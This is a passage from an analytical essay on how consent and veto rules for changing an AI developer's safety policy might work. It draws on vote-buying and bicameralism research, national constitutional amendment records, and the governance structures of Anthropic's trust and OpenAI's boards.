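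In this example the problem disappears once β reaches 1.33, because the harm from a bad change is then large enough for each body to follow its own evidence. Requiring all three consents also becomes the best rule at that value. So strategic voting seems to be a weaker objection to unanimity when harmful changes are common or catastrophic.

The result also requires that the bodies share the same goals, can't pool their evidence and care about the outcome rather than how their own vote looks. Boards and trusts can usually talk before they vote, although Feddersen said in a profile by Chen (2002) that unanimity rules do not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought. Trustees who expect public blame for a bad approval also have a reason to refuse however the others vote.

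People have voted this way in experiments. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three or six under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The model explained individual votes well, but the groups' decisions differed from its predictions. The results therefore support the mechanism more than the claim that unanimity leads to worse decisions.

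### The price of passing and the price of blocking

A body may also judge a change correctly but vote the wrong way because an interested party has influenced it. That influence could be a bribe, a promised job, funding for a trustee's institution, or a threat to end an evaluator's contract. Suppose the interested party would need 10 units of resources to win over the board, 6 to win over the trust, and 3 to win over an outside evaluator, all of which initially oppose what it wants.

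| Rule | Price of passing a change | Price of blocking a change |
|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 10 | 10 |
| Board and trust | 16 | 6 |
| Board, trust and evaluator | 19 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 9 | 9 |

Under a consent rule, the interest must win over every veto holder to pass a change, so it pays the sum of their prices, but it can block a change by winning over only the cheapest one. Adding a veto therefore never lowers the price of passing a change and never raises the price of blocking one. Under the two-of-three rule, both prices are slightly lower than for the board alone, because the interest can leave out the most expensive body.

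The risks of capture follow the same pattern. If an interest has an independent one-in-ten chance of controlling each of three bodies, it has a 0.1% chance of controlling all three but a 27% chance of controlling at least one. Adding vetoes therefore makes it harder for an interest to loosen a safety policy, but also gives it more ways to block a tightening.

How much this matters depends on who wants to stop the tightening. The most obvious opponent is the developer itself, but its board can already refuse at no cost, so adding a trust and an evaluator doesn't make refusing easier. The danger is greater if the board favours a stricter policy and someone else, such as a large investor or a customer, does not. If the board alone decided, that party would have to pay 10 to block the change, but with three vetoes it could pay 3.

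A developer could avoid this by requiring the extra consents only for changes that loosen the policy. Someone would then have to decide which changes count as loosening, which would be hard for a package that loosens some rules and tightens others, like version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

These prices assume that only one side is trying to influence the bodies. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) added an opponent who always gets the last chance to respond, and showed that buying more votes than necessary can then be cheaper than buying a bare majority. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) set out the model for any voting rule. In this model, a reformer makes offers first, then a defender of the status quo sees them and decides whether to outbid them.

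Suppose the defender would spend up to 10 to block a change. If all three bodies must consent, the defender needs to win only one of them, so the reformer has to offer each body 10, or 30 in total. If any two of the three can pass the change, the defender has to win two, so each pair of the reformer's offers must add up to at least 10. The reformer can therefore offer each body 5, for a total of 15. Paying only two bodies would cost 20, because the defender could win the third for almost nothing and would then need just one of the others, so the reformer would have to offer those two 10 each.

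The reformer therefore needs three times the defender's budget under the three-consent rule and one and a half times under two-of-three. *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) uses this multiple, the "hurdle factor", to study how legislatures organise themselves. If the defender moves first instead, it only needs to match the reformer's budget under the three-consent rule, because the reformer must outbid it at every body. Under two-of-three, the defender needs one and a half times the reformer's budget.

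In the simplest version of this model, bodies don't care which policy wins. Le Breton and colleagues instead assume that bodies care about the outcome and that the reform benefits society. If each of three bodies would need a third of a dollar in payment for every dollar of social benefit it gave up, the reformer would need twice the defender's budget under unanimity, rather than three times. So bodies that value good policy make a needed change easier to pass, even when all of them have vetoes.

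Myerson and Diermeier also found that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a legislative chamber to add hurdles to its own procedures. In their model, a chamber chooses its internal rules to attract the largest payments from lobbyists, and a stricter rule can increase those payments when lobbyists already need other bodies' consent. A board and a trust don't compete for bribes, at least not openly. But a trust that wants more bargaining power might have a similar reason to adopt a supermajority rule, and a consent rule that requires the trust's approval without specifying how the trust must vote would allow it.

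When a rule needs only some of the votes, a buyer can sometimes spend less by bribing more members than the rule requires. In a three-member example in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, bribing two members costs 2, but bribing all three costs only 8/9. Members who expect the others to go along think their own votes are unlikely to matter, so they accept less. The paper cites Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, who tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the others. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) uses a similar model and finds that, when members vote simultaneously, a buyer who wants to be sure of success must bribe at least 50% more of them than the rule requires. This tactic would not work under a three-consent rule, because any one refusal stops the change.

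One interest might also control all the bodies at once. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies this possibility through a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Anyone who controlled the court could easily produce a unanimous conviction, so one dissent was a sign that the judges were independent. Dewan shows that, if capture is likely enough, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of guilt than a vote with one dissenter.

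With only three bodies, that reversal requires a very high risk of capture. If the bodies are certain to be free of capture, all three are eight times as likely to approve a needed change as a harmful one. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a single interest controls them all, the ratio falls to about 3.6. That chance would have to exceed 56% for the ratio to drop below 1.3, the ratio for a two-to-one vote. With 23 judges, a tiny chance of capture can be enough for the reversal. A consent rule can't use the Sanhedrin's remedy because it requires the bodies to be unanimous. But a trust could publish its members' individual votes so that outsiders can see whether anyone ever dissents.

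### Hold-up

A veto holder can also engage in hold-up, which means refusing consent to a change it has no real objection to until it receives an unrelated benefit. For instance, trustees might agree that a threshold is obsolete but withhold approval until the developer funds a research programme they like. Stephenson quotes James Madison's warning in the *Federalist Papers* that supermajority rules would let minorities "extort unreasonable indulgences" in return for agreeing.

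Hold-up gets worse as the number of veto holders grows. If a needed change is worth 60 to the developer and one body demands 25, the developer can meet that demand and still gain from the change. If three bodies each demand 25, the total of 75 exceeds the change's value to the developer and the change fails, though everyone might have preferred it to the status quo. Each body also has a reason to settle last, because the developer would then lose the whole deal if that body refused. Under a two-of-three rule, the developer could seek consent from the other two bodies if one asked for too much.

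A rule against hold-up is hard to write because a body can always give a safety reason for refusing consent, and because some trades are useful. If a body accepts looser safeguards in exchange for more openness, the bargain stays within the safety policy, and outsiders can judge whether it was a good one. Trading consent for money or a board seat falls outside the policy. The developer can start such a trade as easily as the veto holder can, and it is then buying consent.

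### Vetoes after a change has passed

Vetoes also make a change harder to reverse once it has passed, and Stephenson argues that this can encourage more extreme changes. A party in power has a reason to hold back when its opponents could easily undo anything they strongly dislike. That reason weakens when reversal needs many consents, so a party that briefly has enough support may push through as much as it can.

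Suppose a loosening is worth 10 a year to a developer for two years, and pushing it through costs 15 in negotiation and bad publicity. If a new board would reverse it after one year with probability 0.8, the expected benefit is 12 and the developer won't pursue it. If extra vetoes cut that probability to 0.2, the expected benefit is 18, and the developer goes ahead as soon as it can get the necessary consents, perhaps during a commercial crisis or while a trust has unusually permissive members. Stephenson's model shows that this added incentive can outweigh the greater difficulty of passing changes, but not that it usually does.

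### What repeated dealing changes

The arguments so far mostly treat each decision separately, but a board and a trust would deal with each other for years. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) argue in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, that repeated dealings can let a system with more veto players adapt its policies better than one with fewer.

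Their first model has three players, two periods and policies that vary in two dimensions. In the first period, the players with vetoes choose a policy and decide whether to lock it in for the second. Then an economic shock moves everyone's ideal policy by the same amount. If only two players have vetoes at a time, each has a one-in-three chance of losing its veto before the second period. They may therefore lock the policy in to protect themselves, even though this prevents a useful adjustment.

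For example, suppose the players' ideal points form a triangle with sides of 6, and a player's loss is the square of its distance from the policy. Two players with vetoes choose the midpoint between their ideals, so each loses 9. If they leave the policy open, each has a two-thirds chance of keeping its veto in the second period. Each can expect to lose 9 again if it keeps its veto and 27 if it doesn't, which averages 15. If they lock the policy in, each expects to lose 9 plus the average squared size of the shock, so they lock it in whenever that average is below 6. If all three players always have vetoes, nobody fears exclusion, so they leave the policy open and adjust it after the shock.

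In the second model, players divide a budget in every period, and a shock determines which player can use the money best. They all gain in the long run if the money goes where it is most useful, but the players with vetoes can break this arrangement and split the money among themselves. Two veto players could each take half of the budget, while four could each take only a quarter. Adding veto players can therefore reduce the temptation to break the arrangement, so the group may keep adapting to shocks without changing policy for opportunistic reasons.

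Tommasi and colleagues also compared countries. After controlling for income, region and legal origin, they found that a country's ability to adapt its policies was not negatively correlated with either the stability of those policies or its number of veto players. Chile's policies, for example, seemed both more stable and more adaptable than Argentina's. They describe part of this evidence as preliminary, and broad national indices could easily miss a real effect. The findings count against the claim that more vetoes always make policy less adaptable, but they don't show that adding vetoes helps.

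A consent rule could meet one condition of their argument quite well, since it would name the same bodies for every decision. A trust that expected to review the next ten amendments would have a reason not to exploit its veto over the first, because the board could refuse to cooperate later. Trustees with short terms would have less reason to hold back. Another condition in the models is that everyone gains from adapting to a shock. A sudden jump in AI capabilities might instead make the trustees want stricter safeguards and the board want more freedom to compete. Even bodies that expected to work together for years could then have little to agree on.

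## What two-chamber and federal amendment rules have achieved

Legislatures and national constitutions have long required several bodies to agree to a change, and a company could borrow two designs from them. Under a bicameral rule, two bodies with different constituencies must approve the same text. About 80 countries have a bicameral legislature, according to International IDEA, which advises governments on democracy. Under a federal rule, a central body proposes a change and a set fraction of separate units, such as states, must ratify it.

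A bicameral rule gives both bodies a veto, whereas a federal rule usually lets a change pass even if a few units object. Suppose a developer's board proposes changes and any three of four other bodies can ratify them. As in the earlier example, each body independently approves 80% of needed changes and 40% of harmful ones. About 66% of needed changes and 7% of harmful ones then pass, compared with 64% and 16% when the board needs only one trust's consent. The federal rule does better on both counts, but the developer would have to find four bodies that don't tend to make the same mistakes.

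### The case for a second chamber

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made an influential argument for second chambers in *The Bicameral Legislature*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They start from a weakness of elected assemblies. If districts elect members by simple majority and the members decide by simple majority, just over half the voters in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of all voters, can control the result. A minority that cares strongly about an issue can therefore get its way by trading votes.

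If a second chamber is added whose districts each contain an even mix of voters from all the first chamber's districts, the same quarter of voters could in principle control both chambers, but Buchanan and Tullock think this coalition would be too hard to hold together. Replacing a member whose vote counts in both chambers could take two other voters, so that member could demand twice the usual reward. Organisers could do as well by winning a quarter of voters for each chamber separately. If those two groups overlap only by chance, the coalition contains 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16 of all voters.

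A single chamber would need a seven-eighths majority to require as much support as two chambers with different districts, but that rule would also obstruct measures that most voters want and nobody strongly opposes. A second chamber hardly affects such measures, because a majority spread across the country usually wins in both. The whole benefit depends on the chambers having different districts, as Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2012) set out in *Towards a theory of bicameralism*. If the districts are the same, a quarter of voters is again enough to win. Testa, in *Bicameralism*, calls a second chamber that represents the same voters "at best irrelevant".

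Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, makes a similar point without voters. If an assembly's members are divided into two equal chambers without regard to their views, a bare majority of the whole assembly is enough to carry both. If five eighths of a motion's supporters end up in one chamber, the motion needs the support of about two thirds of all members. Two chambers can therefore work like a supermajority rule in one, and a fairly small difference in how members are sorted has a large effect on the support a motion needs.

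In *Bicameralism*, Levmore (1992) thought that requiring two chambers to agree would make legislation less hasty and protect the status quo more subtly than a supermajority rule in one chamber, which looks undemocratic. That same year, the political scientist William Riker gave a more substantial reason for preferring two chambers. He argued that when simple majority rule has a core, meaning an option that no majority would vote to replace, two chambers can still reach it, whereas a supermajority rule might block the move. When there is no core, he argued, two chambers make it harder for shifting majorities to keep replacing one another's decisions.

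Bottom, Eavey and colleagues (2000) considered Riker's evidence, a comparison of Britain and the United States, suggestive at best. Their paper, *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*, reports an experiment with 40 groups of six students. Each group chose a point on a two-dimensional map, and each student earned more the closer it was to their own ideal point. Ten groups decided by simple majority. The other thirty were split into two chambers of three, and a majority of each had to agree. Every group had the same set of preferences, but the researchers varied which members shared a chamber.

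Two of the three ways of dividing the six members into two chambers created a core, and the groups' choices clustered closely around it. The third way created no core, and choices varied much more, as they did in single-chamber groups. Two chambers alone were therefore not enough to produce stability. Members whose position made them pivotal also earned more, so dividing the members differently changed who benefited.

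Testa reports that ideologically polarised chambers can make capture easier, an exception to the rule that another veto makes a change more expensive to buy. Brown and Garlick (2023) argue that a second chamber needs enough institutional capacity to check the first. Przeworski cites evidence that countries with one chamber and no outside veto are no more prone than other countries to violate rights or make capricious policy.

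A second chamber can also learn from the first. In a model Testa describes, legislators have imperfect information about a bill's quality, so the second chamber treats a large majority in the first as a sign that the bill is good. According to Przeworski's account of this research, the US Senate in effect requires a four-fifths majority in the House. It never votes on 45% of the bills the House passes.

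In a company, the board would be the first chamber and an independent trust the second, each deciding by majority. A trust that saw how the directors had voted could use their margin in the same way. The 7/16 figure doesn't apply, because a company has no counterpart to voters and districts. The condition behind it still applies, so a trust whose members resemble the directors would add little that a higher board threshold could not.

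### Four national amendment rules

The United States, Australia, Switzerland and Canada all combine a central decision with the consent of separate regions.

| Rule | Who proposes | Who must agree | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Article V | Two thirds of each house of Congress | Three quarters of the states (38 of 50) | 27 of 33 ratified |
| Australia, section 128 | Parliament | A majority of voters nationally, and in four of six states | 8 of 45 carried |
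| Switzerland, double majority | Parliament, or 100,000 citizens by petition | A majority of voters, and 12 of 23 cantonal votes | About three quarters of parliament's proposals and a tenth of citizens' initiatives |
| Canada, general formula | Usually the federal parliament | Seven of ten provinces with at least half the population | One amendment, in 1983 |

**United States.** Members of Congress had introduced roughly 11,985 proposals to amend the Constitution by January 2025, many of them duplicates, according to the U.S. Senate's *Measures Proposed to Amend the Constitution*. *Proposals to Amend the U.S. Constitution* (Leubsdorf, 2024) records that Congress approved 33 and the states ratified 27. Congress therefore stopped more than 99% of proposals, and the states stopped about a fifth of the rest. The states may matter more than this suggests, since 13 of them can block an amendment,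 even if they contain less than 5% of the population, and Congress has little reason to pass one they would refuse.

Amendments to the US Constitution have become rarer even though Article V has not changed. The states ratified eleven amendments between 1913 and 1971 and only one since, which Congress had proposed in 1789. The Amendments Project's *Rewriting the Constitution* describes the constitution as effectively unamendable since the 1970s and attributes this mainly to political polarisation. In veto-player theory, this means that congruence fell while the number of vetoes stayed constant.

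Two thirds of the state legislatures can also require Congress to call a convention to propose amendments. They have never done so, but the National Constitution Center's *Article V Constitutional Conventions* notes that the possibility can push Congress to make more modest reforms. The states therefore have some influence over the agenda as well as a say over the amendments Congress sends them.

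A developer could copy Article V by letting its board propose changes by a two-thirds vote and requiring three of four named bodies to ratify them. Any three of those bodies could also jointly demand that the board consider a change. But a company has no equivalent of the fifty state governments, which exist independently of the body that proposes amendments.

Section 128 of Australia's constitution normally requires an absolute majority in both houses of parliament before a referendum, although one house can sometimes proceed without the other. Voters have approved eight of 45 proposals (Kildea, 2025), most recently in 1977 (Australian Parliamentary Library, 2023).

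The Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendum Background* reports that five Australian proposals won a national majority but failed to carry a majority of states. A 1937 proposal to give the federal government power over aviation won 53.5% of the vote but, as The Spectator Australia points out, carried only two states. A 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament on the same day won 62.22% of the vote, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table of Australian Referendum Results*, but carried only three states. It would have passed if voters had not rejected an amendment in 1974 that would have made half the states sufficient.

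The requirement for state majorities therefore accounts for five of the 37 defeats. Without it, 13 of the 45 proposals would have passed, or 29%. State constitutional amendments need no double majority, and Kildea also found that voters approved nine of the 12 that state governments put to them. State proposals may have been less controversial, but the double majority explains only a small part of the gap between state and federal results, because most federal proposals also lost the national vote.

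The Swiss rule is very similar to Australia's. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote each, and a tie among the cantons defeats the amendment. By the end of 2020, ten proposals had won a majority of voters but failed in the cantons. The latest, an initiative to make companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, won 50.7% of the vote.

Swiss voters approve about three quarters of the amendments that parliament puts to them, while Australian voters have approved fewer than a fifth. Swiss citizens' initiatives need the same double majority, but voters had accepted only 26 of roughly 230 by early 2024. Several parties in parliament usually negotiate a proposal before it goes to a vote, whereas an initiative's supporters need only collect signatures. This suggests that negotiating early with the other bodies might affect an AI developer's success rate as much as the approval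 threshold does.

A company version of the Australian or Swiss rule would have the board propose changes, then require a majority of all employees as well as majorities in most departments. Departments are a poor counterpart to states or cantons because management can merge, split or restaff them before a vote.

Canada's general amending formula, in the Constitution Act of 1982, requires resolutions from the federal parliament and from the legislatures of seven provinces with at least half the population. The Senate can only delay an amendment, since the House of Commons can go ahead without it after 180 days. Some subjects, including the amending formula itself, require every province to agree.

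The general formula's only success was a 1983 amendment on the rights of Aboriginal peoples. The next major attempt, the Meech Lake Accord, failed in 1990 even though eight provinces with well over half the population supported it. Parts of the accord needed unanimity and the governments had presented it as one package, so all ten provinces had to approve the whole text. In Manitoba, one legislator, Elijah Harper, prevented a vote before the deadline by refusing to waive the legislature's normal procedure.

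A 1996 federal law made Canada's constitution harder to amend without changing the amendment rule itself. The law bars government ministers from proposing most amendments under the general formula until Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia and a sufficient share of the Prairie and Atlantic provinces have agreed. This gave some provinces a veto they did not have under the constitution.

A developer copying Canada's formula could have the board propose a change and require agreement from two thirds of the named bodies, provided they held at least half of the total weight assigned to all of them. Canada weights its provinces by population, but a company would have to invent its own weights.

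### Measuring how hard amendment is

Donald Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) is the best-known attempt to compare such rules. It covers the constitutions of 32 countries and the 50 American states. Lutz gave each step in an amendment procedure a difficulty score, based largely on how often amendments had succeeded under different rules in the American states, and added up the scores. Constitutions with more difficult procedures had fewer amendments per year, and longer constitutions had more.

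Scores on his index can also miss large differences in how often countries amend their constitutions. Australia scored 4.65 and Switzerland 4.75, but Switzerland amended its constitution eight or nine times as often. In *The Politics of Imperfection* (1997), John Ferejohn reanalysed Lutz's data and found that special majorities, or separate approvals within the legislature, were associated with fewer amendments, while ratification by states or voters had no significant effect. This modestly supports a bicameral rule over a federal one, although 32 countries is a small sample for separating the effects of several rules.

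For *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton used the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of national constitutions since 1789. They pointed out that published indices often differ on which constitutions are hard to amend. They proposed that countries have an "amendment culture", a shared attitude to how readily people should change the constitution, and measured it by how often each country had amended its previous constitution. This measure predicted the amendment rate better than the formal rules did.

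If a country's new constitution has an amendment rule like the old one's, however, the old amendment rate partly reflects that rule, and some of the rule's effect will be mistaken for an effect of culture. Also, a country that expects to make many changes may choose an easy amendment procedure.

In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), Tsebelis disputed that conclusion. Adding up scores ignores absorption, so he used veto-player theory to calculate rigidity from the amendment rules of about ninety democracies. He also revised the prediction. Rigid rules should keep significant amendments rare, but countries with easy rules may amend often or hardly at all, because an easy rule permits amendments without requiring them. The average relationship between rigidity and amendment frequency can therefore look weak even if very rigid rules strongly limit amendments. His results fit this prediction.

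The two sides also count different things. Ginsburg and Melton studied how often countries amended their constitutions, while Tsebelis was concerned with significant amendments. Neither approach measures whether the blocked amendments deserved to fail. A developer might make frequent small corrections to its safety policy and one change that removes a central commitment, and a consent rule would exist mainly for that one change. Tsebelis's approach therefore seems more relevant to whether a veto could stop such a change, and Ginsburg and Melton's to how often a company will revise its policy.

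### When change moves to interpretation

People who cannot amend a constitution may get a similar result by persuading someone to interpret it differently. Lutz thought that a country with an old, rarely amended constitution had probably found another way to revise it, such as judicial interpretation.

After the US Supreme Court struck down two federal laws against child labour, Congress approved a child labour amendment in 1924 by 297 votes to 69 in the House and 61 to 23 in the Senate, according to Leubsdorf. Too few states ratified it. In 1941, the Court reversed its position and upheld a new federal law restricting child labour, which made the amendment unnecessary. The Equal Rights Amendment of 1972 also fell short in the states, but courts used the existing guarantee of equal protection to strike down many laws that discriminated by sex.

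Something similar happened after Australia's aviation amendment failed in 1937. In 1965, the High Court allowed the federal government to regulate air safety even on flights within a single state, largely under the government's existing power over external affairs. The states whose voters had blocked the amendment had no vote on this change.

Courts can also block such a route. In 2014, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the federal government needed the consent of seven provinces to introduce consultative elections or fixed terms for senators. The next government instead set up an independent board to recommend new senators, which required no constitutional amendment. This changed how senators were chosen, but a later prime minister could abandon the practice without any province's consent.

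A safety policy has no counterpart to these courts unless the developer creates one. If the developer's executives decide what a threshold means, they can reinterpret it after failing to amend it. A consent rule borrowed from a constitution would therefore need to name an interpreter whom the executives do not control.

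## When the board, the trust and the safety committee want the same thing

A consent rule that names a board, a trust and a safety committee could contain three independent vetoes or barely more than one, depending on who chooses the members. A company creates the bodies that check it, and the same few people may choose the members of all three. A parliament, by contrast, doesn't choose the voters, states or provinces that must ratify its constitutional amendments.

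In the earlier example of fallible bodies, each body approves 40% of harmful changes, so each independent veto multiplies the proportion that passes by 0.4. If three bodies share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, they let 23.2% through. They are then equivalent to log 0.232 / log 0.4, or about 1.6, independent vetoes. If they share a judgement 80% of the time, they are equivalent to 1.2.

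### Four tests of independence

Outsiders can check four things that affect or reveal how often two bodies share a judgement, which nobody can observe directly. The first is who appoints and removes the members. People tend to appoint others who think like them, and a member who could lose the job has a reason to keep the appointer happy. Removal probably matters more once a dispute has begun. A trustee who needs reappointment next month risks more by disappointing her appointer than a judge with life tenure does by disappointing the president who chose her.

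Overlapping membership is easier to check than shared financial interests. Someone who sits on two bodies will usually vote the same way on both, so the second vote adds little. Financial interests can align bodies that have no members in common. If directors and trustees both own stock, both gain from approving a looser policy that raises the share price. Consulting fees or the hope of a later job can have the same effect and are harder to see.

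The last test is whether the bodies have ever disagreed on the record. Suppose half of all proposals are needed, and the trust sees only those that the board has approved. At the approval rates in the example, two thirds of the proposals that reach the trust are needed, and an independent trust would approve 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 2/3 of what it saw. It would approve three in a row about 30% of the time, but ten in a row less than 2% of the time. A long run of approvals is therefore fairly strong evidence that the trust is not judging independently. The exception is when the board drops any proposal it expects the trust to refuse, because the trust's veto could then have a large effect without ever being used.

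### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Under the structure described in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), the trust elects four directors and the shareholders elect three.

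A consent rule that named the shareholders as a separate body would usually give the founders a veto, and two of them are already directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the publicly traded shares. Some of the other votes are not independent either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two charities have irrevocably given their votes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

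The table shows each body's members in October, the month before the listing. The trustees come from Lichtenberg's list, the directors from *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), and the committee members from KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

| Body | Members | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs, one vacancy | Existing trustees, consulting Anthropic |
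| Board, trust's seats | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | Trust |
| Board, other seats | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi | Shareholders (since the listing, in effect the founders) |
| Board's safety and risk committee | Liddell, Narasimhan | Both come from the board |

Anthropic's trustees elect most of the board that runs the company, and the company has had a say in who the trustees are. The founders helped select the first trustees, as Stokel-Walker notes. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and Anthropic has said that they consult the company when they do. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

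KSL reports that the trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee.

The trust and the board each had an empty seat in October. The trust had appointed Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July and Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, in October. Its remaining vacancy dates from August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

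The vacancy on the board may have mattered more. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced in April that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down about five weeks later, and loops found that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. This left three trust-appointed directors and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If he and the other two shareholder-elected directors agreed, the trust's three directors could not have stopped them. Only the trust could restore its majority, by filling the empty seat.

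No trustee is also a director, which counts in favour of the trust's independence. The safety and risk committee is less separate, because both its members are directors and both appear to hold seats that the trust fills. (Loops inferred by elimination that the trust had elected Liddell.) If the committee had a veto, either member could still stop a change that every other director supported, because a majority of the committee requires both votes. But this would last only as long as the board kept the same people on the committee.

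The trustees are fairly independent of the company financially. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing Bernanke's appointment that they hold no equity, and the trust's special stock has no economic rights. Each founder, by contrast, owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

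A ban on equity doesn't prevent trustees from having other financial interests in Anthropic. Cuéllar joined the trust in January and took a senior job at the company seven months later. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a financial interest in staying on good terms with it. Stubbs has a much weaker link to the company. As an adviser at Harvard, he helped its arts and sciences faculty get access to AI models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

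Anthropic does worst on the last test. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, expressed doubt that the trust could act against the stockholders' wishes. Outsiders still seem to know of no decision on which trustees and directors openly disagreed. For years, they also couldn't check the trust's powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's terms as undisclosed a few days before Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus.

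### Whether a trust veto would add anything

Anthropic's trustees have only a consultative role in changes to the safety policy, but they can replace most of the directors who approve those changes. This gives the board a reason not to pass an amendment the trustees would strongly oppose. The trustees also presumably chose their directors for their judgement on such questions, so they will probably support an amendment that those directors support. If so, giving the trust a veto would be redundant, because the board's decision would already reflect the trustees' views. Trustees might also hesitate to overrule their own appointees in public, since this would suggest they had chosen badly.

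However, replacing directors is a burdensome way to object. Suppose the board wants a strictness of 4, the trust wants 6 and the existing policy is at 7. A trust with a veto would refuse anything below 5. Without a veto, it has to replace directors until the board restores the old policy. If the trust dislikes doing this as much as it would dislike a policy one point further from its ideal, it will act only against policies below 4, so the board can safely choose 4. The veto therefore makes the policy one point stricter. It would make no difference if the trust didn't mind replacing directors.

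Replacing directors would probably be quite difficult. The trust left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months, and finding several new directors during a public dispute would be harder. By contrast, an amendment to Anthropic's policy can take effect on the day the company publishes it.

The trust's directors also don't have to vote as the trustees would. With all seven seats full, an amendment needs four votes, so the three shareholder-elected directors need to persuade only one of the trust's four directors. To avoid a trust veto, they would also have to persuade three of the five trustees, assuming the trust decided by majority.

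A veto would also slow the board down a little and create a separate record of the trustees' decisions. Trustees who only give advice can say afterwards that the board ignored them, or say nothing. If their approval were required, each amendment would carry their names, and journalists and regulators could ask about any refusal that was disclosed.

The trust and the directors it elects probably agree most of the time, so a trust veto would change few amendments. It would matter most when they disagreed and the trust had not yet replaced any directors. The veto would also be vulnerable, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

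### OpenAI's two boards

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company and, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove all the company's directors. No outside body appoints the Foundation's own directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls the people in this position at OpenAI and Anthropic "self-appointed mission guardians". Fried also said in an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had selected the current board himself.

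The overlap is much greater than at Anthropic. By May 2026, the Foundation had put all but one of its directors on the commercial board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of Fried and Reiter's paper. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September and attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote.

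A second vote can add little when the two boards share most of their members. Suppose the same seven people make up the whole commercial board and hold seven of the nine seats on the Foundation's board. If they vote the same way on both, any proposal that gets at least five votes on the commercial board already has the five it needs on the Foundation's. After the commercial board approves a proposal, the Foundation can reject it only if the first vote was four to three and both of the Foundation's other board members oppose it.

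People who sit on two boards might vote differently on each if their duties differed. A commercial director normally has to consider investors, while a charity's director has to consider its mission. But according to the summary of Fried and Reiter's paper, OpenAI's commercial directors must ignore investors entirely on safety and security matters. This should make the commercial board more careful, but it also removes one reason for a director who sits on both boards to vote differently on the Foundation's.

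The SSC is more independent than the full Foundation board because its chair has no seat on the commercial board. How much this helps depends on the committee's voting rule. If the committee decides by majority and most of its members are also commercial directors, the chair can object to a release but can't block it alone.

The Foundation owns 26% of the commercial company, which gives it a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. The money is for charity rather than for the directors, but they would still have more to spend if a looser policy raised OpenAI's value. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

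In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, who returned four days later. That board was willing to act against management, but most of the directors who removed him then left, and the dispute came before today's two-board structure. The Foundation and the commercial board have had no comparable public clash since, which is unsurprising because they share most of their members. Taking the four tests together, OpenAI's two boards seem to provide little more than one veto, while Anthropic's trust and board seem to provide somewhat more than one.

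### How appointments bring bodies together

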